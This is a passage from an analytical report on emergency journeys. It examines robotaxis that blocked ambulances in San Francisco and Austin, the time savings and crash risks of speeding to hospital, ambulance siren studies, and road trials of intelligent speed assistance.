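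A fire department crew reported that two Cruise cars blocked two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, so a police vehicle in another lane had to move before the ambulance could leave. "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor [patient] outcome," the crew wrote, as quoted in Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. Cruise replied that the ambulance had a clear path past its car and left as soon as the crew had loaded the patient.

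Video footage conflicts with parts of both accounts. Cruise showed its video to the newsletter that published *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, and it contradicted the department's claim about two lanes. The stalled cars stood in one lane, one behind the other, while other traffic squeezed past on the right. The front car drove off before the crew had loaded Davis. The rear car stayed for about a minute after loading, until a fire engine backed up and let the ambulance pass on the left. Popular Science, citing footage given to the *New York Times*, put the gap between loading and passing the car at roughly 90 seconds. Cruise's statement that the ambulance left immediately is therefore hard to accept, though the right-hand lane may have been wide enough for it to leave sooner.

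Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay was unlikely to change the outcome for someone so badly injured. The fire department later stated that its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. Most plausibly, a stalled Cruise car delayed the ambulance by about a minute, and the delay probably did not cause Davis's death. The car was stuck for more than six minutes in all, and even a one-minute delay might have been more harmful to a patient with less severe injuries but a blocked airway.

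### Austin, March 2026

On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's bar district. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger stopped across Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance. Waymo said the car had detected that the road ahead was blocked and was trying to make a U-turn, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

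A bystander filmed what followed, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructed the sequence. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the side of the car with a phone to reach Waymo's staff. Getting into the car took about another 30 seconds, and switching off the automated driving system and driving into a nearby garage took nearly a minute more. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

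Emergency officials played down the effect. An ambulance service spokesperson said in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* that the officer had cleared the way "without a significant impact to patient care". An ambulance commander later testified that the ambulance had taken another route. Both statements may be true, but the harm was small partly because another route existed.

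A second blockage that night received less attention at first. After firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances, four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, and ambulances backed up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told city council members in April that police and firefighters had waved the cars forward for several minutes without success. The cars moved only after crews contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle. City officials had expected the company to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) from a major emergency, but found that it had closed off a much smaller area.

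Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. That may be enough on an ordinary night, but during a mass shooting or a power cut like San Francisco's in December 2025, several cars and the police officers beside them can need help at once.

### Obeying a rule or misjudging the scene

Few of these blockages came from a conflict between a traffic rule and an emergency. This matters because letting a car break rules will not help if its software cannot tell what is happening around it.

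The car on Nueces Street failed at planning. It detected that the road was blocked and began a sensible manoeuvre, but could not finish it once people and vehicles had closed in. No reported rule required it to stay sideways across the street. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that people can "muddle through" a new and uncertain situation, and that machine learning is at its worst in those conditions.

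The Cruise car in San Francisco probably stalled for a related reason. Understanding AI explained that both Cruise and Waymo programmed their cars to stop and wait for instructions when the software was unsure of the situation. Stopping is usually harmless and helps prevent crashes, but near an accident or a fire, a stationary car can become a hazard.

Rule-following is more relevant to the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told council members that automated vehicles were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers giving the directions". Under US traffic law, an officer's directions generally override a signal, so a car that waits at a red light while an officer waves it on is obeying the wrong rule. But Holmes recalled that the lights had changed several times while the cars stayed put. If they had simply been obeying the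 signal, they should have moved on green. The software may have failed to interpret the officers' hand signals or treated the people in the road as a reason to wait.

In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described how fire engines sometimes meet a Waymo nose to nose on a narrow street, and the car detects the siren and stops. Traffic law generally requires drivers to pull over and stop for a siren so that emergency vehicles can pass. The Waymo follows the requirement to stop but still blocks the engine. A human driver might reverse to the corner or mount the kerb.

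Other incidents involve vehicles that did not follow the rules closely enough. In October 2024, a Waymo drove past uniformed Austin police working at an intersection with lights and sirens on, according to a police report quoted in Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). A year later, another entered an Austin fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. The Austin school district has issued Waymo at least 25 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses. In one of the bus incidents, a human override caused the violation. The NTSB found that a remote assistant had wrongly told the car it could proceed, The Texas Tribune reported.

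Ranked rules could help the car that stops in front of a fire engine, because clearing the road would rank above staying off the kerb. They would do little for a car whose software does not recognise a hose. For that car, and for the one on Nueces Street, the quickest remedy is for a person to take the controls. The Austin officer did this in about a minute and a half. Waymo lets emergency crews take the controls, but not passengers.

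### Counting the incidents

The two cities keep records for different purposes, so their totals are hard to compare.

| Record | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Fire Department reports released to *Forbes* | April 2022 to August 2023 | About 70 | Waymo and Cruise cars that obstructed or worried emergency crews |
| San Francisco Fire Department internal reports described to ABC7 | Start date unstated; to July 2026 | 31 | Incidents that officers reported to a deputy chief |
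| City of Austin dashboard | 2023 to April 2026 | 248 | Collisions, near misses, blocked traffic, ignored police directions and other complaints |
| Austin-Travis County EMS | Waymo's first nine months in Austin | 99 | Emergency calls about "sleepers" |

The San Francisco reports contain the best evidence of actual delay. The Frisc, a local news site, reported that one fire engine had to back up and go round the block, which took four minutes. In another case, a Cruise car entered a crash scene where a police officer was guiding a reversing fire engine. The officer jumped out of the way, and in the confusion the engine hit a parked car. Some other reports describe cars that passed through a scene without seriously hindering anyone.

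The later total of 31 is lower than the earlier one of about 70, so the two probably count different things and the drop is not evidence of improvement. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie did say in July 2026 that he had seen improvements over the previous couple of years. Within a week, he also wrote to the state to complain that Waymos had blocked key streets on the Fourth of July.

Austin's figure is broader and less rigorous. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* says staff compile the dashboard from other city departments and from residents' calls to the city's non-emergency line, and officials say nobody independently verifies the reports. The total was 230 just after the shooting and 248 by late April, which suggests nine or ten new reports a month, up from an average of six or seven. Waymo's expansion or publicity could explain the rise, since residents who have seen a video of a blocked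 ambulance are more likely to report a stalled car.

The number of incidents also has to be compared with the miles driven. Understanding AI divided the San Francisco incidents by the more than 4 million miles that Waymo and Cruise had driven in the city since the start of 2023, and found fewer than one per 60,000 miles. The physicians interviewed for the article said that human drivers commonly get in the way of ambulances but rarely sit frozen for minutes. The newsletter's guess that driverless cars are the bigger nuisance is reasonable, but nobody has measured the difference, because there is no equivalent figure for human drivers.

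### Official responses in 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless-car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He listed cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to such situations a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

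With this wording, Morrison describes the problem as one of competence. He did not suggest that the cars were following the law too strictly, and most of his examples involve perception or planning. The distinction between incompetence and overly strict obedience is less clear for blocked ambulances, because a car can block one by obeying a red light.

The letter named no company and gave no dates or places, according to Shepardson's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (2026). Shepardson cited a recent local media report that a Waymo in Dallas had partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July and reminded them of its enforcement powers. But Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that the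 agency had not opened a formal investigation into the problem and that it was unclear what penalty a company would face. Waymo declined to comment. Meanwhile, the agency was loosening other rules for automated vehicles and had begun work on national competency standards for them.

Texas has gone further on paper. Since the end of May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers without a driver. Companies must certify that their vehicles can comply with traffic laws and supply a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The department can investigate a company and suspend or revoke its authorisation. Austin can count incidents but not set rules, because the state has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017.

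These requirements address people outside the car. A plan for emergency crews might have shortened the blockage on Nueces Street, although Waymo already had one and the officer followed it. Such a plan would not help a passenger having a heart attack. The certificate of legal compliance may even discourage companies from letting their cars speed for a sick passenger, since it would be harder to sign for cars designed to break the limit.

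Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, proposed charging companies a fee to recover the cost of false emergency reports and obstructed crews. In July 2026 the city attorney was drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect by the end of the year.

### Who publishes the cases

The Tesla hospital stories came from drivers and relatives who were glad to tell them. Someone who died on the way to hospital in a Tesla could not report it, and a grieving family might not know or care which features were on. The stories therefore prove that a Level 2 car can carry a very ill driver to an emergency department, but they don't show how many other drivers tried it and arrived too late or crashed.

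Companies also choose which cases to publicise, and they can publish a rescue without disclosing how often their systems fail. Waymo announced the birth and called itself "proud to be a trusted ride for moments big and small", but it refused to give Watson the video of the attack. It also declined to attend Austin's public meeting about the shooting and instead gave officials a confidential account of the event. Tesla published its page about the Georgia journey on June 16, 2026, seven months after the event. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), which criticised "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data, has the same date, probably by coincidence.

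The cases critics cite are also selective. The San Francisco memos became public because a *Forbes* reporter requested them, and they record only the fire department's side of each encounter. Firefighters have no reason to write a memo when a robotaxi pulls over properly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies heavily on press reports, so an event that no journalist covered is unlikely to appear in it. One dramatic event can also produce dozens of articles. The incident filmed on Nueces Street became the best-known case of a blocked ambulance, even though the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe held up more vehicles, apparently for longer.

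Investigators and video have corrected early accounts more than once. The driver in Katy blamed the software until the NTSB examined the crash, and Cruise's footage disproved part of the fire department's memo. No comparable evidence is public for any of the hospital journeys. A log of the Georgia trip would show the car's speed, warnings and arrival time, which a doctor could use to begin estimating whether "Mad Max" made any difference to the patient.

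## How much time speeding saves in an emergency, and what it risks

Whether the "Mad Max" profile helped the patient on the Georgia journey depends partly on how many minutes it saved. On a trip at a steady speed, a driver who exceeds the limit saves:

distance × (1/limit − 1/higher speed)

A driver who covers 13 miles at 40 mph arrives in 19.5 minutes. At 50 mph the trip takes 15.6 minutes, which saves 3.9 minutes, or 18 seconds a mile. At that rate, the driver would save less than a minute over 3 miles and nine minutes over 30. The same 10 mph increase saves less time at higher speeds, so going from 60 to 70 mph saves only 1.9 minutes over 13 miles. If the last 9.4 miles in Georgia had all been open highway, driving at 85 mph instead of 70 would have saved about 1.4 minutes.

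### Why drivers save less than they expect

The formula applies only where the driver can hold the higher speed. If queues and traffic lights leave half of the 13 miles clear, the saving falls to just under two minutes. A driver who speeds between two red lights may wait longer at the second.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A study on young male drivers’ performance and cognitive shifts*, measured how much time hurrying saved on a 7.1 km urban route with ten traffic lights. Thirty-one young men drove the route normally and then, usually a day later, in a hurry, with cash prizes for the fastest five. Hurrying cut the average time from 16.0 to 14.1 minutes. Nearly all of the time was saved between the lights, and within 50 metres of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In a survey beforehand, 78% of drivers expected aggressive driving to shorten a trip with many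 lights. Hurrying probably saved more time in this experiment than it usually would, because the roads were quiet and the men already knew the route when they hurried.

Everyday savings are smaller still. *Speeding in urban environments* followed 106 drivers for five weeks and found that speeding saved the average driver 26 seconds a day. The University of Minnesota's *Driving the speed limit cuts millions in fuel costs* (2026), an analysis of 120 million US trips, found that keeping to the limit would add less than a minute to the average day's driving. Fortune (2026) gives the figure as 54 seconds over 28.6 miles. These averages include a lot of driving at or below the limit, so they understate what a determined driver could gain on one clear road.

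Drivers also misjudge how much time speeding saves. Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed* describes a "time-saving bias" in which people overestimate the time they gain by speeding up from an already high speed and underestimate the gain from a low one. Over 10 km, going from 90 to 130 km/h saves two minutes, while going from 30 to 45 km/h saves almost seven. In a survey by NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, teaching drivers about speed and time made their estimates of the savings lower but not more accurate. In an emergency, this bias could lead a driver to take the biggest risks on the motorway, where extra speed saves the least time. A route that avoids a slow town centre might save more.

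### The added crash risk

Researchers often estimate the danger of higher speeds with the power model:

crashes at the new speed = crashes at the old speed × (new speed ÷ old speed)^exponent

Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, pooled studies of roads where a new speed limit or a change in enforcement had altered the average speed. In their power model, crashes and deaths change by the ratio of the new speed to the old, raised to an exponent. Their best estimates of the exponent were 3.9 for injury crashes and 5.5 for deaths. For a driver who goes from 40 to 50 mph, the model predicts about 2.4 times as many injury crashes (1.25^3.9) and 3.4 times as many deaths (1.25^5.5). An exponential model, which uses the difference between the two speeds instead of their ratio, fits the data about as well.

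| Version of the model | Injury crashes at 50 mph, compared with 40 | Deaths at 50 mph, compared with 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Power model, best estimates (exponents 3.9 and 5.5) | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |
| Exponential model (0.06 and 0.08 per km/h) | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Power model, simple pooled averages (exponents 2.4 and 4.4) | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |

These multiples already account for the shorter driving time, because the studies compared crashes on the same stretches of road before and after the change.

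The figures look more precise than they are. Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. Among studies of roads with average speeds around 55 km/h, exponents ranged from 1.4 to more than 10. Most of the pooled studies also measured changes of less than 10 km/h in the speed of all traffic, but the driver in the example goes 16 km/h faster while others may keep to the limit. Three Australian studies of individual drivers found a similar or slightly weaker relationship, but they did not control for differences between the drivers. An older analysis of 526 estimates, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, found that speed had a smaller effect in towns than in rural areas. A reasonable rough estimate is that speeding doubles or triples the risk on the 13-mile trip, not counting any added risk from running red lights.

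A tripled risk can still be small. *Speeding in urban environments* estimated that speeding on 100 km/h roads caused one death for every 18,947 hours it saved and one injury for every 1,407. At those rates, drivers who each saved 3.9 minutes would cause one death in about 290,000 trips and one injury in about 22,000. These figures come from everyday driving on faster roads, and a frightened driver would probably do worse. Even so, they suggest that moderate speeding on a clear road could be worth the risk if a patient's survival depends on minutes, but for other patients it adds danger without any medical benefit.

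### Ambulances with lights and sirens

Ambulance crews face the same choice between time and safety, and researchers have measured both. *Time savings associated with lights and siren use by ambulances* (Shekhar and Clement, 2024) combined nine studies that compared the same routes with and without lights and sirens. The average saving was 159 seconds (95% confidence interval: 100 to 219 seconds).

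Hunt, Brown and colleagues, in *Is ambulance transport time with lights and siren faster than that without?*, found a smaller gain in a city of 46,000 people. An observer timed 50 ambulance trips with sirens, and a paramedic then drove the same routes without them, at the same time of day and day of the week. Sirens saved an average of 43.5 seconds. A private driver in town would struggle to save even that much, since other drivers have no reason to make way.

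The added crash risk is greatest when the patient is on board. Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2018), in *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk*, analysed US records from 2016 covering 19 million responses to 911 calls and 13.9 million trips to hospital:

| | Crashes per 100,000 without sirens | Crashes per 100,000 with sirens |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the patient | 4.6 | 5.4 |
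| On the way to hospital | 7.0 | 17.1 |

Adjusted for differences such as location and time of day, the odds of a crash on the way to hospital were 2.9 times as high with sirens. This amounted to about one extra crash in every 10,000 trips. The researchers counted only crashes that delayed the ambulance, so they missed minor ones and crashes between other vehicles after an ambulance has passed. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* (Wham, Nicke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these "wake effect" crashes are about five times as common as those that involve the ambulance.

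Wham and colleagues also examined whether sirens helped 3,161 stroke patients, three-quarters of whom travelled with sirens on. Trips averaged 8.9 minutes with sirens and 11.6 without. After adjustment, patients who came with sirens waited half as long for a brain scan, but they did not receive clot-dissolving drugs or have a clot removed significantly sooner after arrival, and they did not leave hospital in better condition. The researchers timed treatment from arrival at the hospital, so a patient who arrives 2.7 minutes earlier may still start treatment that much earlier. Crews tended to use sirens for more severe strokes, and the adjustment may not have fully corrected for this.

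Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, reviewed 115 studies of 691,056 patients and could not establish a link between how soon help arrived and whether patients survived. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. If ambulances reach the sickest patients fastest, this can hide the benefit of speed, because those patients are more likely to die. Three-quarters of the studies concerned cardiac arrest, which accounts for a small share of ambulance calls.

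### Patients who arrive by car

Gunshot patients who reach hospital by private vehicle die less often than those who come by ambulance, but this does not establish that private transport is safer. *Temporal Trends in Mortality from Gunshot Wounds for Emergency Medical Services* (Muller, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 355,913 US patients from 2007 to 2021. Of those who came by private vehicle, 4.0% died in hospital within 30 days, compared with 19.1% of those who came by ambulance. Much of this gap arises because people with the worst injuries are more likely to need an ambulance. After adjustment for injury severity and other factors, the odds of death were still 2.2 times as high for ambulance patients in 2007–2009 and 1.6 times as high in 2019–2021. The adjustment cannot account for differences that hospitals did not record, and the database has no journey times for private cars.

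If part of the remaining gap is real, it is probably because a friend's car can leave at once, while an ambulance has to reach the patient first and its crew may then treat the patient before setting off. This head start doesn't depend on speeding, so a car that cannot exceed the speed limit would keep most of the advantage.

Police cars in Philadelphia provide a closer comparison, because officers there also take victims straight to hospital. *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma* (Winter, Hynes and colleagues, 2021) reports on 3,313 patients with gunshot, stab or similar wounds. Among patients with similar injuries, 24-hour death rates were similar for police and ambulance transport. The most severely injured were more likely to reach hospital alive if police drove them. However, a police officer has a siren and is used to driving under pressure,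 unlike a relative.

Results from other countries do not show a clear advantage for private cars. In a German registry, *Effect of private versus emergency medical systems transportation in trauma patients* found death rates of 5.0% after private transport and 13.2% after ambulance transport. The rates expected from the patients' condition were 5.9% and 12.4%, which accounts for most of the gap. Fewer than 1% of these patients had gunshot wounds. In a study in Oman, summarised in *What is known about the quality of out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, 8.1% of patients died after private transport and 5.3% after ambulance transport, but the difference could easily be chance. Only 27 of the 657 patients in *Prehospital transportation of severe penetrating trauma victims in Sweden* came by private vehicle, too few for a firm comparison. All these studies concern injuries, so they offer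 little guidance on heart attacks or strokes.

### When a few minutes matter

Few ambulance calls are so urgent that minutes matter. *The impact of using time critical intervention‐based dispatch thresholds* (Jarvis, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reports that US crews use lights and sirens on 86% of responses but give time-critical treatment in fewer than 7% of them. According to the trade publication EMS1, an investigation written for NHTSA suggested using sirens on fewer than 5% of trips to hospital. Watanabe and colleagues list exceptions including a blocked airway, failing breathing, uncontrolled seizures and injuries that need emergency surgery. *Lights and Siren Transport and the Need for Hospital Intervention* (Bertholet, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) explains that ambulance crews in Lausanne also rush patients with certain heart attacks, suspected strokes and cardiac arrests to hospital.

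Huang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) found in *Effect of emergency medical service response time on fatality risk* that the odds of death after crashes on a Chinese freeway rose by 2.6% for each extra minute before help arrived. If the same rate applied to the journey to hospital, a 3.9-minute delay would raise a 10% risk of death to almost 11%, or nearly one extra death per hundred patients. *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash* cites a Spanish analysis of more than 1,400 crashes, in which the probability of death was one-third lower when help came ten minutes sooner. Neither result proves that the delay caused the deaths. But even if the true effect were only a tenth of the Chinese estimate, the added risk from a 3.9-minute delay would far exceed the risk of one death in 290,000 trips.

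Whether someone drives or waits for an ambulance usually affects the arrival time more than speeding does. Suppose an ambulance takes 10 minutes to reach a patient who is 13 miles from hospital. The crew stays for 15 minutes, the most that American Heart Association guidelines recommend for a suspected stroke, and then drives for 17. The patient arrives after 42 minutes, compared with 19.5 minutes in a car that leaves at once and keeps to the 40 mph limit. Driving at the limit saves more than 20 minutes, and speeding saves about four more. For someone with severe internal bleeding that only a surgeon can stop, the 20 minutes saved by not waiting could be decisive.

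The ambulance, however, brings treatment to the patient after 10 minutes. This matters most when the patient's heart or breathing has stopped, because a driver cannot give chest compressions or rescue breaths. Callers can also get instructions by phone while they wait.

An ambulance is usually the better choice for a suspected heart attack or stroke too, if one can come soon. The crew can begin treatment, choose a suitable hospital and warn its staff. Wham and colleagues found that stroke patients waited 31% less time for a brain scan when the hospital had been warned. On a 20-minute wait, that is about six minutes, more than the driver in the example saves by speeding. A relative can also phone ahead, as the family in Georgia did, but may not know which hospitals can remove a clot.

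Driving to the hospital makes most sense on a long rural trip with no ambulance nearby. Driving at 50 mph instead of 40 saves nine minutes over 30 miles, and there are few traffic lights to reduce the gain. But speed has a larger effect on crash risk in rural areas, and after a crash several people may need the same distant ambulance. Meeting the ambulance on the way could save more time than speeding. If it is 30 miles away and both vehicles travel at 40 mph, driving towards it cuts the wait from 45 minutes to about 23.

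### Frightened drivers without sirens

The ambulance figures come from professional drivers with sirens. A frightened parent or partner has no siren and usually no training, and may keep turning to look at the patient. Sirens add to stress even for professionals, according to the review *Driving the ambulance*. The young men on the route with ten traffic lights showed no significant rise in heart rate when they hurried, but they were competing for a prize and nobody's life was at stake.

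Ambulance crash rates may also overstate the risk of some private trips, such as driving at 50 mph on an empty 40 mph road, because crews with sirens may pass red lights and push through traffic. But a private driver who runs a red light without a siren is probably in more danger than an ambulance crew.

No study seems to have measured how often untrained people crash while taking a patient to hospital. Researchers would need to know why each driver was speeding and count the trips that ended safely as well as the crashes. The power model cannot provide this crash rate because it describes ordinary traffic. A doubling or tripling of the risk is probably too low an estimate for a driver who is both speeding and panicking.

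## Road trials of cars that limit speed

Drivers have tested speed-limiting cars on public roads since at least 1999. They sped less in these cars, but often overrode the limit when the car allowed it. Researchers measured speeds far more carefully than drivers' reasons for overriding. Neither the British override rates nor New York City's count of button presses shows how many overrides, if any, were responses to emergencies.

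### The European trials

Between 1999 and 2002, Sweden ran large-scale trials in four towns, including Lund and Umeå. Researchers tested both advisory systems, which only inform or warn the driver, and intervening systems, which act on the accelerator or engine. Britain and Belgium also tested both kinds, while Denmark tested only advisory ones, according to Edinburgh Napier University's *Adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance in UK Vehicles* (2024). Intervening systems did more to keep drivers within the limit. France, Austria, Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands and Spain also held trials, according to *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* by Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024).

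In early British work, Comte (2001) compared simulators with real roads. In the simulators, ISA lowered both average and maximum speeds at places such as curves and village entrances. On the road it lowered only maximum speeds, probably because the sample was small and the traffic varied widely. Drivers were more willing to accept a system they could override. *Would those who need ISA use it* cites two studies with the same result, and in both, drivers became more accepting after using ISA.

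The main British trials ran from 2004 to 2006. Over six months, participants drove without ISA, then with a version they could override, then without it again. Lai and Carsten, in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, found that ISA reduced excessive speeding and variation in speed. On roads with a 70 mph limit, the speed that only the fastest 15% exceeded fell from about 80 mph to close to 70 with ISA, then returned to about 80 after it was turned off.

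The British drivers overrode ISA 16% of the time in 70 mph limits, 13% in 20 mph limits and 2–8% in other limits, according to Day, Norman and colleagues (2023) in *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*. On a motorway, 16% is almost ten minutes in every hour, far more than emergencies could explain. More likely, drivers were keeping up with traffic exceeding 70 mph, or found 20 mph too slow for a clear street. Any overrides in real emergencies would be indistinguishable from these ordinary ones in the percentages.

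Giving drivers this freedom probably reduces the safety benefit. Day and colleagues cite an estimate that intervening ISA in every car could cut serious road injuries by up to 29%, compared with 12% if drivers could choose when to use it and 3% if it only gave advice. These figures are projections rather than injury counts from the trials.

Lupson describes a London trial of ISA on two bus routes from May 2015 to January 2016, in which ISA was more effective in 20 mph limits than in 30 mph limits. According to Yahoodik and colleagues, the share of time buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another. London has required ISA on all new buses since 2019.

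### New York City's fleet

New York City began fitting ISA to municipal vehicles in 2022, starting with 50. It had equipped 500 vehicles, including cars, vans, heavy trucks and school buses, by October 2024 and about 700 by May 2026. The city exempted police cars, other first responders' vehicles and the mayor's police detail. Eric Adams, then mayor, said he needed to travel at "a non-traditional rapid speed" to reach emergencies, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot*. The exemption is reasonable, but it excluded from the trial the vehicles most likely to face an emergency.

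The device uses GPS and a map of speed limits. For most of the trial, it stopped a vehicle from accelerating once the vehicle was 11 mph over the limit, and it capped speed at 65 mph everywhere. It does not brake, so a vehicle can still go faster downhill. Drivers cannot switch it off, but a dashboard button lifts the restriction for 15 seconds. The city provided the button for emergencies, malfunctions and situations such as merging onto a highway, where driving much slower than other traffic could be dangerous.

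On the 40 mph road to the hospital, this device would not intervene until 51 mph, so a driver doing 50 would never need the button. A driver who wanted to do 60 would have to press it again every 15 seconds.

Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 vehicles with ISA to 270 similar vehicles without it, over the 60 days before and the 60 days after the city activated each device. They counted only the time when a vehicle was travelling within 5 mph of the limit or above it, because a driver stuck in traffic cannot speed. The table shows the share of that time vehicles spent more than 11 mph over the limit.

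| Speed limit | ISA vehicles, before | ISA vehicles, after | Vehicles without ISA, same later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.68% |
| 40 mph | 9.09% | 4.20% | 10.89% |
| 50 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 6.55% |
| All roads in the city | 3.17% | 1.14% | 3.43% |

The overall reduction was 64%. Speeding by less than 11 mph, which the device allowed, did not change. The comparison group makes it unlikely that weather or the season caused the drop, so the result is good evidence that the device works as a limiter. The evaluation did not measure crashes.

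The evidence for habitual speeders is weaker. In 130 vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts, severe speeding fell by 49%, but the researchers had only 30 days of data from before and 30 from after, and no comparison group. In the main group, 109 of the 115 worst vehicles improved, compared with 89 of the other 116. Part of that gap would probably have appeared without any device, since a vehicle with an unusually bad two months is likely to do better in the next two.

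Drivers of the first 50 vehicles pressed the override button about 600 times in four months, mostly in the early weeks as they tried out the technology, according to Government Fleet, a trade magazine. City of New York's *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* (2023) reports more than 133,400 miles of driving, so drivers pressed the button roughly once every 220 miles. The presses lifted the restriction for at most two and a half hours in total. If the vehicles averaged 20 mph, that is less than 0.04% of their driving time, far below the British rates. The 11 mph allowance probably explains much of the difference, because New York's drivers could keep up with most traffic without an override.

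The city said it would find out why drivers had pressed the button, but the 2024 evaluation includes neither the reasons nor a later count. Keith Kerman, who runs the city's fleet, said that drivers rarely used the button after the initial tryouts, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City’s In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026). His remark suggests that few drivers felt constrained by the limit, but it doesn't establish whether any later presses were urgent.

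### Urgent situations in American fleets

The best evidence on speed limits that drivers cannot override comes from company fleets. In *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues spoke or corresponded with managers of eight American fleets that had used ISA to stop vehicles from accelerating past a set speed. Most of these fleets ran heavy trucks. Four allowed no override, although two of those set the limit slightly above the legal speed. Three allowed an override, and one did not specify.

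Overrides generally lasted 10 or 30 seconds, and some fleets also limited how often drivers could use them, for example to twice per trip or once every two minutes. These settings suit merging or overtaking. Two 30-second overrides would cover one minute of a 20-minute drive to hospital. Some proposed devices for convicted speeders are similarly restrictive, and a Minnesota bill would allow three overrides a month.

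Drivers in nearly every fleet disliked ISA at first, and in two fleets a very small number quit over it. Some told their managers that it was unsafe to merge into fast traffic when the device had the wrong limit, or that driving more slowly than everyone else exposed them to aggressive driving. One manager thought an override button was important where limits change, because the device sometimes took a few seconds to apply the new limit. On an on-ramp, the driver may have to reach highway speed in those seconds.

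Drivers generally became more accepting of ISA over time, though some managers described them as "resigned" to it. Drivers came to value it because it helped them avoid speeding tickets and protected them in court. The study describes no crash in which a truck could not accelerate out of danger, but it probably would not have captured a near miss that no driver reported to a manager.

The one medical emergency in the study was a driver's seizure, during which the device helped by preventing the vehicle from accelerating. The danger came from the vehicle's movement rather than from reaching hospital late, so this was not an emergency journey. The case shows that a firm limit helps when the person pressing the accelerator is incapacitated. An override that responds to any hard press can be dangerous in that situation, as the crash in Katy, Texas, showed.

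Day and colleagues interviewed 40 British private motorists, 20 whose cars had intervening ISA and 20 whose cars did not. Many in both groups wanted an override to avoid hazards and to pass cyclists or slow vehicles quickly. Those who feared it would respond too slowly were mainly people without ISA, along with a few users who had little experience of the system. This suggests that some of the worry comes from unfamiliarity, although the researchers did not test how quickly any override worked.

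Whether ISA would stop people from driving quickly in an emergency depends on its settings, which a driver cannot infer from the name "ISA". In their New York evaluation, Yahoodik and colleagues list the belief that it would among "public misconceptions". That description is fair for the European soft limit, but the belief is correct for the four fleets with no override, and New York's 15-second button would also make a long, fast journey difficult.

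Some fleets also report fewer accidents. One manager estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by about 30% after installation. Western Express, which began fitting ISA to its 3,600 trucks in 2020, had 22% fewer weather-related incidents in the first quarter of 2026 than its average for earlier years, according to *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist*. The company credits slower speeds in areas it had mapped as risky. A single quarter is weak evidence, because the weather may have been milder.

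### Misread speed limits

An override also lets drivers overrule the system's errors, which are common where the limit changes. In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published road tests of three cars with ISA. *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the worst car showed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the limit changes. The best scored 98.4% and 90.3%. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) identifies the worst car as the MG ZS.

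All three cars identified the correct limit over more than 90% of the distance driven, as the EU requires. Long stretches of road with one limit raise that score, but drivers notice the errors at the start of each new zone. Even the best car got about one in ten limit changes wrong. The testers also saw the cars report limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 15 and 100 mph.

Many of these errors cause only an unnecessary warning. They are more serious when ISA is linked to adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed automatically, because the car may brake or accelerate unexpectedly. One driver told Day and colleagues that his car sometimes read the signs on the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 mph to 50. If this happened on an emergency journey, the driver could override it by pressing the accelerator, but would have to work out what the car was doing while worrying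 about a passenger.

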